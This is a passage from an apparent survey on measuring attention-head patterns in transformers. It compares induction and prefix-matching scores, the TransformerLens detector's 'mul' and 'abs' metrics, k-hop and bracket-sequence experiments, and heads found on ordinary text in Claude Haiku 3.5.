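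In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for heads that can find the answer to a question in a long document, where the answer may span several tokens and occur more than once. For each question token, they total the attention on all document tokens that overlap an occurrence of a correct answer. They then average over the tokens of each question, over the questions in each of five task families, and finally over the families, so long questions don't count for more than short ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the 16 highest-scoring heads out of 1,024.

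Treating all the targets as equal may be a poor hypothesis. In A B … C B … A B, the last B has two earlier copies, but only the first follows an A. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens, leaving out sinks. Across all heads, a key that followed a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as one that followed a single-token match, and a key that followed a three-token match drew even more. A target pattern can reflect this by giving keys that follow longer matches a larger share of the attention. A distance between distributions would account for those shares, which target mass does not measure.

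### TransformerLens's detector

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the insides of transformers, has a head detector that compares every head in a model with a target matrix. Users can supply their own matrix or choose one of three built-in patterns: previous-token heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend to earlier copies of the current token). TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* describes two scores, "mul" and "abs", and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) contains the code.

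The default, "mul", is the attention on target cells divided by all the attention in the matrix:

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}A_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}$$

"abs" is 1 minus the absolute difference per row, averaged over all n rows:

$$\text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} \lvert A_{ij} - T_{ij} \rvert$$

TransformerLens recommends "mul" for exploration and "abs" for precise work, and gives the example of a head that should put 0.2 of its attention on token X and 0.8 on token Y. With "mul", the intended pattern has a 1 in the cells for both tokens, so splits of 0.2/0.8, 0.5/0.5 and 0.8/0.2 all score the same. With "abs", those cells can hold 0.2 and 0.8, and the three splits score 1, 0.4 and −0.2 on that row.

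This advantage disappears if the target matrix contains only zeros and ones, as all three built-in patterns do. Let K be the number of target cells and M the total attention on them. The differences on the target cells add up to K − M. Each row of attention sums to 1, so the other cells hold n − M in total, and that is also their difference from zero. Therefore

$$\text{abs} = 1 - \frac{(K - M) + (n - M)}{n} = \frac{2M}{n} - \frac{K}{n} = 2\,\text{mul} - \frac{K}{n}$$

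K/n is the same for every head on a given text, so the two scores rank the heads in the same order unless the user excludes some tokens.

A perfect head can score less than 1 because a row without a target still adds 1 to the total attention but nothing to M. If |R| of the n rows have a target, M is at most |R|, so "mul" is at most |R|/n. When each of those rows has one target, K equals |R|, and the maximum for "abs" is also |R|/n. On A B C A B C, a perfect induction head gets 0.5 by both measures. Dividing its "mul" score by |R|/n converts it back to target mass, which is 1 for this head.

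Using more than two copies lowers the "abs" score of even a perfect head. A row with three targets contains three ones, but the head's attention in that row sums to 1, so a perfect head gets 2 − 3 = −1, which the documentation describes as a perfect mismatch. On four copies of 25 different tokens, a perfect induction head gets 0 for each row in the first copy, 1 in the second, 0 in the third and −1 in the fourth. Its overall "abs" score is 0, while its "mul" score is 0.75. Users can avoid this problem with "abs" by using only two copies, or by supplying a matrix that gives each of k targets the value 1/k.

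The detector's option to exclude the first token works differently for the two scores. For "mul", the code sets the first column of the attention matrix to zero before computing both sums. This rescales the matrix as a whole, so rows with less attention on the first token count for more. An induction head that attends to the first token when there is no match, and otherwise attends perfectly to its target, now scores 1. For "abs", the code sets the differences in the first column to zero but doesn't rescale anything. On the row in the earlier example, the sink head's "mul" score rises from 0.6 to 1, while its "abs" score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. "abs" is safer when sinks are strong, because a head with 0.99 on the first token and 0.01 on the target gets 1 by "mul" but only 0.01 by "abs".

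The TransformerLens code published in April 2026 has two problems. If a user supplies a list of texts and the name of a built-in pattern, the function processes each text without passing on the other options, so choosing "abs" or excluding the first token has no effect. And when "mul" excludes the first token, it overwrites the stored attention weights, so the first column is already gone if the user reuses those weights for a second score.

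### Prefix-matching and previous-token scores

The prefix-matching score is the target mass of the induction pattern, usually on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. They averaged the relevant attention weights within each text, then across ten such texts. They report that some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores without the start token.

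Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give an explicit formula for N tokens shown twice. If r is a token's position in the first copy, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{r=1}^{N-1} A_{N+r,\,r+1}$$

For the sequence A B C A B C, N is 3, and the sum covers rows 4 and 5, whose targets are positions 2 and 3. It leaves out row 6, whose target, position 4, is in the second copy. With their N of 1,000, leaving out one row makes almost no difference.

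Other papers vary the length and the number of samples. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a study of what a model keeps from an earlier stage of training, shows the model 128 random tokens twice. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) averages over the second copy in 30 random sequences. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses four copies of 50 tokens. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places one token, A, in each half of a random sequence, rather than repeating a whole sequence. It puts a token B after the first A and measures attention only at the second A.

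| Paper | Test text | Rows scored | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, four times | every token with an earlier copy | 10 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 128 tokens, one planted repeat | the second A | 10,000 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 common tokens, twice | second copy, except its last token | 1 |
| *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* | 50 tokens, four times | copies 2 to 4 | 25 |
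| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | random tokens, twice | second copy | 30 |
| *What Survives the Reset* | 128 tokens, twice | second copy | 16 |

The two designs with four copies are similar, but their scores can differ by a factor of two. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* adds up the attention on all valid targets in a row and then averages over rows, so a perfect head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues describe an average over all the matrix entries that point to a target. With four copies of 25 tokens, there are 25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 150 such entries, but they lie in only 75 rows, and the attention in each row sums to 1. Taken literally, this description gives a perfect head a score of 75/150 = 0.5.

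The score for an uninformative head also depends on which query rows are scored. *What Survives the Reset* gives chance as 1/128 (about 0.008) and reports a score of about 0.006 for an untrained model. Queries in the second copy have between 129 and 256 visible keys, so uniform attention would score about 0.005 on average, which is closer to the untrained model's score.

Published scores for the same model can differ widely. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.31 over the heads of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues, also using random tokens shown twice, report 0.195 for their 16 selected heads in that model and 0.023 for the rest, which gives a mean of about 0.026 over all heads. The test texts differ, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. The higher figure is also hard to reconcile with other researchers' findings on attention sinks. If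 an average head in this model gave 31% of its attention to the induction target and most of the rest to the first token, it would have almost nothing left for other tokens. The 0.31 may therefore include some rescaling that the formula doesn't show. Comparing either number with a score from another paper would be unwise until someone recomputes both.

The previous-token score is simpler because every row after the first has exactly one target. Olsson and colleagues take a text from the training distribution and average the attention from each token to the one before it. Hoogland and colleagues use 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and measure only the last token's attention to its predecessor. *What Survives the Reset* computes the score on its repeated random tokens, alongside a "self score" for attention to the current token. Its clearest previous-token head scored 0.99, and an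 induction head in the same model scored 0.70.

### Before, on or after the earlier copy

The papers also define three different targets for prefix matching, at least in their wording, and a head that scores perfectly by one definition scores 0 by the other two. For the second B in A B C A B C, the usual target is position 3, the token after the first B. This is the target in the formula in Bajaj and colleagues and in the verbal definitions in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), *What Survives the Reset* and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. Hoogland and colleagues instead define the score as attention from the second copy of a token to the first copy, which would be position 2. The appendix of Olsson and colleagues describes attention to the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which would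 be position 1.

The wording in Olsson and colleagues' appendix is almost certainly a mistake, like the similar wording in their main definition. In their small attention-only models, the score correlated well with a second measure, which they computed from the weights. It measures how well a head can match the current token against what previous-token heads have written into the keys. An induction head uses this match to find the token after an earlier copy of the current token.

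Hoogland and colleagues' definition is probably a slip too. Their test sequences have a B planted directly after the first A, which would serve no purpose if the first A were the target. The heads whose scores rise during training are also the ones whose keys come to depend on previous-token heads, and matching A with A doesn't require that dependence. Checking their code would settle the question. A score implemented from the text alone would detect duplicate-token heads.

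In some models, the heads that match tokens attend to the earlier copy itself rather than to the token after it. Ma and colleagues selected heads in three models by the same procedure, then checked where those heads attended when a token in the question also appeared in the document. In Llama, the selected heads put 8.99% of the question token's attention right after its matches, compared with 0.38% for the other heads. In Mistral, the figures were 3.78% and 0.19%. In Qwen2.5, the selected heads instead put 7.01% of their attention on the matching token itself, compared with 0.31% for the other heads. A standard prefix-matching score would not count that attention. Scoring both positions takes one extra line of code and distinguishes a head that matches tokens in a different way from one that doesn't match them at all.

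## When theory predicts an attention pattern, do trained models learn it?

Some trained models learn the predicted pattern, and others solve the task just as well with a completely different one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, 2023) trained small transformers to complete bracket sequences and found that most of the accurate ones lacked the expected pattern. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, 2024) trained small transformers to chain several induction steps together and found heads that closely followed a theoretical construction. The results seem to differ mainly because bracket sequences have many good solutions and chained induction has few.

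### Chaining induction steps

In the k-hop task, the model repeats the induction step k times. Each hop goes from a token to the token that follows its most recent earlier copy. Here are four hops from the last token of D E C D B C A B F A:

1. The last token is A, at position 10. The previous A is at position 7, and the token after it is B, at position 8.
2. The previous B is at position 5, and the token after it is C, at position 6.
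3. The previous C is at position 3, and the token after it is D, at position 4.
4. The previous D is at position 1, and the token after it is E, at position 2.

The correct output at position 10 is therefore B for one hop and E for four hops.

One might expect k hops to take about k layers. Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that needs far fewer, because every position follows its own chain at the same time and can use the results stored at other positions:

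| Layer | Where position 10 attends | What position 10 then stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, the previous token | the token before it is F |
| 2 | 8, the latest position that comes after an A | one hop leads to 8 |
| 3 | 8, one hop away | two hops lead to 6 |
| 4 | 6, two hops away | four hops lead to 2, which holds E |

By layer 3, position 8 stores the result of its own first hop, position 6, so position 10 gets its second hop by attending to position 8. By layer 4, position 6 stores the result of its own two hops, so position 10 goes from two hops to four. Each further layer doubles the number of hops again.

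Sanford and colleagues give the depth required for $k$ hops as $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, with one head per layer, so 4 hops take four layers and 16 hops take six. The formula works when $k$ is a power of two, but for other values the logarithm should be rounded up. For example, the formula gives three layers for 3 hops, but this construction needs four because three layers reach only 2 hops.

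They also prove, assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, that any reasonably narrow transformer needs depth that grows at least in proportion to log k. This rules out much shallower solutions, but not different solutions of similar depth.

The training experiments used GPT-2-style models with two to six layers and four heads per layer, trained for 100,000 steps on fresh random sequences. Each input was 100 tokens long and used four symbols, with no symbol appearing twice in a row. The first token set the number of hops, from 0 to 16.

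The two-layer model solved one hop but had an error of at least 10% on longer chains. The three-layer model had an error of at most 1% on one and two hops, but its error rose quickly beyond that. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. These limits fit the formula with the logarithm rounded up.

### The heads in the trained models

Solving the task at the predicted depth doesn't prove that a model uses the predicted attention. Sanford and colleagues therefore compared the attention matrices with the position reached after each number of hops. This is the result for the six-layer model on 16 hops:

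| Layer | Target in the construction | Target that a trained head matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous token | previous token |
| 2 | 1 hop | 1 hop |
| 3 | 1 hop | 1 hop |
| 4 | 2 hops | 2 hops |
| 5 | 4 hops | 3 hops |
| 6 | 8 hops | 8 hops |

Only layer 5 departs from exact doubling. In the construction, every position stores the result of up to four hops by the end of layer 4. A layer-5 head that attends three hops away could then reach seven hops, one fewer than the layer-6 head needs. Presumably the other heads in layer 5 supply the missing hop. The paper's discussion of this model gives the expected targets for layers 2 to 6 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops, which is one layer ahead of its proof and makes the match look worse than it is.

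The four-layer model followed the construction on 4 hops, with heads matching the one-hop target in layers 2 and 3 and the two-hop target in layer 4. On 16 hops it got 61% of tokens wrong, compared with 75% for random guessing among four symbols. One head in layer 2 still matched the one-hop target, but the heads in layers 3 and 4 matched none of the targets. This is a useful check on the comparison because it shows that heads can fail to match when the model has not learned the task.

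Some heads also changed their target with the number of hops requested. One head in layer 6 attended one, three, five or seven hops away depending on the task, whereas each layer of the construction has a fixed target. Testing that head on a mixture of tasks would give a poor score for every target, even if the head always attended the same number of hops away within each task.

Models also have routes available other than doubling. Those with eight heads per layer and vectors twice as long did roughly as well as the four-head models with one more layer. Sanford and colleagues point out that even the smaller models' vectors had 128 numbers, more than the 100 tokens in the input, so a position may be able to store much of the sequence and leave some of the computation to the feed-forward network.

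The layer-by-layer comparison above uses only one input, and the numerical scores average over only ten. Those ten inputs contain about 1,000 query positions, so a high score is unlikely to be luck. The targets are also easy to tell apart, because each hop moves further back and no two hop counts share a key position in the same row. But testing more inputs wouldn't show whether a second training run would also produce a three-hop head in layer 5.

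### The score used for the k-hop heads

To compare an attention matrix A with a target matrix B of zeros and ones, Sanford and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\lVert A \odot B \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert B \rVert}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two matrices cell by cell, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared cells. The formula resembles cosine similarity, except that it squares each overlapping weight before summing. Suppose a row has 0.8 on the target and 0.2 on one other key. The numerator is 0.8² = 0.64 and the length of the row is √(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.825, so the score is 0.776. Cosine similarity uses 0.8 as the numerator and gives 0.970.

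| Weight on the target | Weight on one other key | Sanford and colleagues' score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.776 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.707 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.243 |

In this two-key case, a value of 0.8 therefore means that about 82% of the attention is on the target if the measure is Sanford and colleagues' score, but only 57% if it is cosine similarity. For a single row, their score never exceeds the target mass, and it approaches that mass when the misplaced attention is spread thinly over many keys. This makes their score stricter and easier to interpret than cosine similarity.

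Like both TransformerLens scores, it can give a perfect head less than 1. If |R| of the n rows have one target each and the others have none, a perfect head's numerator is |R| and $\lVert B \rVert$ is $\sqrt{|R|}$. The rows without a target still contain attention, which adds to $\lVert A \rVert$ but not to the numerator. If the head puts all of that attention on one key per row, such as the first token, then $\lVert A \rVert$ is $\sqrt{n}$ and the highest possible score is

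$$\frac{|R|}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{|R|}} = \sqrt{\frac{|R|}{n}}$$

Diffuse attention in rows where the hypothesis makes no prediction adds less to $\lVert A \rVert$, so the ceiling rises towards 1 without reaching it. A perfect head's score therefore depends on what it does in those rows.

The ceiling also falls as the number of hops grows. With four symbols, a symbol recurs every four positions on average, and a hop lands one position after the earlier copy, so the average hop covers three positions and eight hops cover about 24. Roughly a quarter of the rows in a 100-token input therefore have no eight-hop target, which puts the ceiling for a head that is sharp everywhere at about 0.87, compared with about 0.98 for one hop. A perfect eight-hop head in layer 6 would therefore score slightly lower than a perfect one-hop head in layer 2. Computing the score only on rows with a target removes the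 problem.

### Bracket sequences and the expected pattern

A bracket sequence is valid if every opening bracket has a partner and the pairs nest properly. For example, ( { } ) is valid and ( { ) } is not. Researchers call the set of valid sequences a Dyck language. After ( { } the only closing bracket allowed is the round one, because the round bracket at position 1 is the last one still open.

A programmer would track this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. A transformer could do something similar by having each position attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. In ( { }, position 3 would put all its attention on position 1. Before Wen and colleagues' study, other researchers had reported heads with this pattern and given it a mathematical basis.

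But a transformer can also find the answer by cancelling out the finished pairs. Suppose position 3 attends evenly to all three brackets, and the value vector of } is the negative of the value vector of {. These two contributions add to zero, so only the round bracket contributes to the average. The feed-forward network can then determine which closing bracket comes next. If several brackets are still open, their value vectors have to encode depth as well as type so the network can identify the innermost one.

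Wen and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Let $s(q,o)$ be the second layer's attention score from a closing bracket q to an opening bracket o, and $s(q,c)$ the score from q to o's partner c. The balance condition is that

$$s(q,o) - s(q,c) = a$$

for every closing bracket q, where a may depend on the pair but not on q. The opening bracket then always gets $e^a$ times the weight of its partner. If the partner's value vector is $-e^a$ times the opening bracket's, the pair cancels in every row.

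The proof that this condition is necessary inserts extra pairs. If a finished pair left some residue, a thousand copies of that pair would leave a thousand times as much and outweigh the bracket that is still open. The extra pairs don't change the correct next bracket, but enough of them would make the model predict it wrongly. A model that is optimal at every length therefore can't leave any residue. For nearly optimal models, a second theorem limits the residue to an amount that shrinks as the training sequences get longer.

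The condition is also sufficient, given suitable value vectors and a large enough feed-forward network. Many attention patterns satisfy it, because it constrains only the difference between two scores. Uniform attention, for example, satisfies it with a = 0. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

The sufficiency result depends on where the model applies normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size. In Wen and colleagues' layout, the model normalises the attention output before adding it to the token's own vector. In the standard GPT layout, the addition comes first, so nothing restores the open bracket's share of the average as it shrinks towards zero in longer sequences. A standard GPT with uniform attention therefore can't be perfect at unlimited length.

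A third theorem shows that individual weight matrices, like attention patterns, can be misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large random transformer can be pruned, by deleting some of its weights, to approximate any smaller transformer. For any one weight matrix, two pruned models can have identical copies of it and still behave differently, so a single matrix does not identify what the model computes.

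### Forty models, forty patterns

Training does not always find the stack-like solution among the many possible ones. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and the random seed.

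To put a number on the differences between seeds, they define the attention variation between two models on the same text as

$$\lVert A_1 - A_2 \rVert^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two attention matrices. They report the average over 40 random initialisations and compare it with the average for random attention matrices. The first three rows of the table below use one sequence of 16 tokens, with four nested pairs of one type followed by four nested pairs of the other. The last three come from an extended experiment with sequences of 19 tokens, up to three bracket types and up to eight levels.

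| Models | Attention variation | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with position encoding | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, no position encoding | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| Extended experiment, layer 1 | 0.05 to 0.23 | 3.33 |
| Extended experiment, layer 2 | 5.1 to 9.3 | 3.33 |
| Extended experiment, layer 3 | 23.6 to 25.7 | 3.33 |

Wen and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that different seeds give very different attention, almost as different as random matrices. The conclusion is probably right, but the values far above the random baseline show that it is a poor comparison. A random row usually spreads its weight over many keys, and two diffuse rows are never far apart. With 16 visible keys, two rows drawn uniformly at random from all possible rows differ by only about 0.11 on average, while two rows that each put all their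 weight on a different key differ by 2. Attention variation therefore depends on how concentrated the attention is as well as where it goes. Shuffling the keys within each trained row would give a fairer baseline, because it would preserve each head's concentration.

The measure also includes rows that have little to do with the hypothesis. Eight of the 16 tokens in the sequence are opening brackets. At each of these, the last unmatched bracket is the current token, so the model doesn't need attention to find it. After two of the closing brackets, nothing is left open. That leaves only six rows that require the model to look up an earlier bracket.

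Low variation between models doesn't imply that they match the predicted pattern, either. The restricted models had a variation of only 0.24, but Wen and colleagues judged from plots that most patterns in models of this kind were not stack-like. Measuring the target mass on the six relevant rows would have shown how far each head was from the stack-like pattern.

Wen and colleagues' theory did better at predicting balance. The more a restricted model violated the balance condition, the worse it tended to do on sequences of 400 to 500 tokens, around 16 times the training length. Adding a penalty for imbalance during training improved accuracy at that length. In a follow-up on incomplete sequences, the correlation disappeared, although the penalty still helped. The theory's prediction concerned the combined effect of attention and values, which can't be determined from an attention matrix.

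Tidy patterns also appeared when the task didn't require them. In models trained to copy their input, some heads attended only to closing brackets, even though each token's vector already encodes the token's identity, which is all that copying needs.

### Bracket models that do use a stack-like pattern

More recent bracket models match the expected pattern almost perfectly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer models with one head per layer, but used 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. In models with 64-dimensional vectors, closing brackets gave between 98% and 99.7% of their second-layer attention to the correct opening bracket. Attention spread evenly would have given it 1.3%. Sharma and colleagues report that the result was stable across seeds and that blocking this attention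 ruined accuracy on distant pairs.

The number of bracket types may explain the contrast. Wen and colleagues' cancelling construction uses a separate direction in the value vectors for every combination of type and depth. Their main experiment needs eight directions and their largest needs 24, which fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. Sharma and colleagues' task would need 200, but their vectors had at most 64 numbers, so the exact cancelling solution doesn't fit, although an approximate one might. The two sets of models also differed in training length and position encoding, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies only the number of types.

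In simple cases, a model can succeed without tracking individual brackets. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracted a short program from a one-layer, one-head transformer trained on a single bracket type with at most two levels of nesting. The program matched the model's perfect accuracy. The program's attention depends only on which tokens the query and key are, so it treats all earlier opening brackets alike and can't single out the last unmatched one.

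### What makes a task force a pattern

Averaging over the context is of little use in the k-hop task, unlike in the bracket task, because the model has to retrieve one particular token, and which token depends on the content of the sequence. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can compute with experiments on trained models. One theory, C-RASP, treats attention purely as uniform averaging and classes k-hop as hard. Small transformers nevertheless learned k-hop and handled sequences longer than those in training. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that C-RASP needs exponentially large programs for a retrieval task that ordinary attention solves efficiently. Uniform attention is therefore a real alternative for simple bracket sequences but not for retrieval.

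Trained models have fit the predicted patterns similarly closely on other retrieval tasks. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer transformer learns to find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Its first-layer heads became previous-token heads and its second-layer heads became induction heads when the loss dropped. Their diagonal attention patterns were clear even when averaged over 32 sequences and all nine heads in each layer, so the result doesn't depend on picking a favourable head.

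Tasks can also require attention to be spread in a particular way. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) trained transformers to imitate simpler models with known attention weights. When the simpler model averaged groups of four image patches, the learned weights within each group were about 1/4. When it averaged each node of a ring with its two neighbours, the learned weights on those three nodes were about 1/3. These matches are convincing because the theory predicts the size of the weights as well as their location. However, the relevant positions were the same for every input, which made the task easier than if the transformer had to find them from content.

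A model may match one layer of a construction better than another. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies sequences in which the next token depends on the token 3, 5 or 7 positions back, and the model must infer the distance from context. The paper compares a hand-built three-layer transformer with trained ones. Their attention was nearly identical in the first and third layers. The second layer varied more, though a diagonal similar to the one in the construction was still visible. A single score for the whole model would have hidden this difference, so scoring each layer separately is better.

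These comparisons require researchers to know the correct attention pattern in advance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) notes that natural language tasks have no single correct pattern, so it uses sequences generated from a known matrix and compares the learned attention directly with that matrix.

### When training chooses between solutions

A task may have more solutions than it appears to. To copy a string of zeros and ones, a model can find the right position by counting, or it can find where the last few symbols appeared earlier and attend to the symbol that followed them. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that a trained model mixed the two methods. The same attention patterns appeared when the model failed on strings longer than those in training, so finding them does not guarantee a correct answer.

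Transformers can solve a task similar to k-hop in a different way, so the theory's success on k-hop doesn't justify assuming the same circuit for every multi-step task. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) trained a transformer on problems such as "A leads to B, B leads to C; where does A lead?". Sanford and colleagues' theory suggests a mechanism with two induction steps: the position of C attends to the earlier B and picks up A from it, so the final query about A can then find C. The trained model did not use this mechanism.

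The training data can determine which solution a model learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained the same two-layer architecture on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. They tracked attention to the previous state and to the induction target, as well as the effective number of positions each layer attended to.

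When the set contained many chains, the first layer attended to the previous state and the second layer formed an induction head. With few chains, the first layer ended up doing the same, but the second layer pooled information from the whole sequence. The model used this information to identify the chain, then relied on memorised statistics for it. For intermediate numbers of chains, the induction pattern appeared and later gave way to pooling, so an induction score measured only at the end of training would have missed the earlier induction pattern. Gibson and colleagues used a concentration measure alongside the match scores, which is worth copying because it shows what a head does when it doesn't match the target.

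Earlier training can have the same effect. Geerts and colleagues found previous-token and induction heads in a transformer trained to look up the order of neighbouring items in a ranking. The model did this well but could not infer the order of items further apart. A model with the same architecture, trained on linear regression problems instead, could make that inference, but its attention was diffuse and it lacked the predicted induction circuit.

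A missing pattern may also mean that the model was trained on too little data. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained models on sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. All the heads first attended to the most important group, then later specialised in different groups. The number of groups the model learned to attend to depended on the size of the training set. A head that does not attend to the third most important group might learn to with more data, so a fair test of the theory should include models trained on datasets of several sizes.

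## Do scores from artificial test sequences hold on ordinary text?

A high score on repeated random tokens shows that a head can match exact tokens, but not how often it does so in ordinary text or what else it does there.

### Why researchers use random tokens

In ordinary text, a head can look like an induction head without matching the current token to an earlier copy. Suppose a passage mentions "New York" twice. At the second "New", a head may attend to the earlier "York" because it followed the first "New", or just because "York" often follows "New" in English. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads on repeated random tokens to exclude the second explanation.

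Random tokens also make the model's predictions easy to interpret. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that a model can't predict the first copy if it has learned no relation between the tokens, so any success on the second copy must come from the context. In GPT-2 small, they found that head L5H1 (layer 5, head 1) attended mostly to the start token during the first copy and mostly to the induction target during the second.

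If the tokens are all different and the sequence appears twice, each query in the second copy has exactly one target, whereas the word "the" in a page of English may have dozens. Some random sequences have the same ambiguity. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) shuffle the tokens of a real document to avoid tokens that the model rarely saw in training, but the shuffled document still contains all its commas and "the"s.

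### Do the same heads score highly on both?

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* computed prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens and on well-formed prompts, and found a similar distribution of scores across heads. This is encouraging, but the prompts were short, fixed-format sentences such as "the boy judged the adult", each given as both text and speech, and they are much more repetitive than a news article. Scores also depended on the kind of token, as 25 of the 50 heads that scored highest on speech tokens were not among the top 50 for text tokens.

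Strong induction heads can look unremarkable on ordinary text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predicted each head's output from its average attention between types of token, then measured how far the real output departed from the prediction. On web text, the induction heads of GPT-2 small ranked in the bottom third of its 144 heads, because web text rarely contains the repetition they respond to. When each passage appeared twice in a row, the departure increased more for four of them, including L5H1, than for any other head.

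Repeating a passage of real text is a useful compromise between random tokens and ordinary text. It keeps the grammar and meaning, and gives every token in the second copy at least one attention target.

### Heads that match rhymes, translations and whole words

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for examining what an attention head does across a large dataset. They computed an induction score, which is the prefix-matching score on ordinary text, for heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely.

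One of these looser heads matched rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. To find out why, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's vectors that correspond to recognisable properties. The largest contribution paired an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, with a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would, although its matching was inexact.

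Luger and colleagues also found heads that matched words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two different lists. A score whose target pattern is based on exact tokens handles all of these badly. It ignores rows in which the current token has no earlier copy, and it counts a failure when there is an earlier copy but the head attends to a looser match.

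A high score on random tokens doesn't mean that a head is literal, either. Olsson and colleagues examined three induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

| What the head does on meaningful text | Prefix-matching score on random tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies repeated text literally | 0.75 |
| Matches words across English, French and German | 0.85 |
| Matches lines of the same category, such as a month and an animal | 0.94 |

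The literal head has the lowest score. The category head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in lists such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number marks the category. These heads also don't follow the layer order in Claude Haiku 3.5, since the translation head was in layer 7 of 40 and the literal head in layer 21. They are hand-picked examples from another model, so they don't disprove the trend, but a head's layer is a weak guide to how literally it matches.

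Tests on random tokens can also miss heads that attend to a different target. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", heads that copy single tokens attend to "window", while heads that copy the whole word attend to "ane", where the model has already combined the three pieces. The two groups overlapped little. Random sequences contain few such words, and a score based on the usual target would not count attention to "ane".

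Feucht and colleagues therefore defined a second score, which measures attention to the last token of the next word. Some heads score high on both, so reporting the two scores side by side is better than sorting every head into one group.

### One head with three behaviours

An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows how a single task can give a misleading picture. Earlier work had studied it as part of a circuit that tracks the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found three behaviours on ordinary text:

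- In years from 1000 to 1999, which the model splits into two tokens, it attends from the second part to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- In long words, it attends between the pieces, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- At a line break, it attends to an earlier line break.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is good evidence that they are distinct. In the first two examples the target is the previous token, so the head would partly match a previous-token pattern. A score averaged over all tokens would not show that this behaviour is limited to years and split words. Each behaviour therefore needs its own target and set of rows.

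Even the rule for years was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. There was no sign of this limit in the dataset examples or the feature analysis.

### When the attended word looks irrelevant

A middle-layer head in the same model put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on "a" (in "we've had a real laugh"). This looks like a mistake from the tokens alone.

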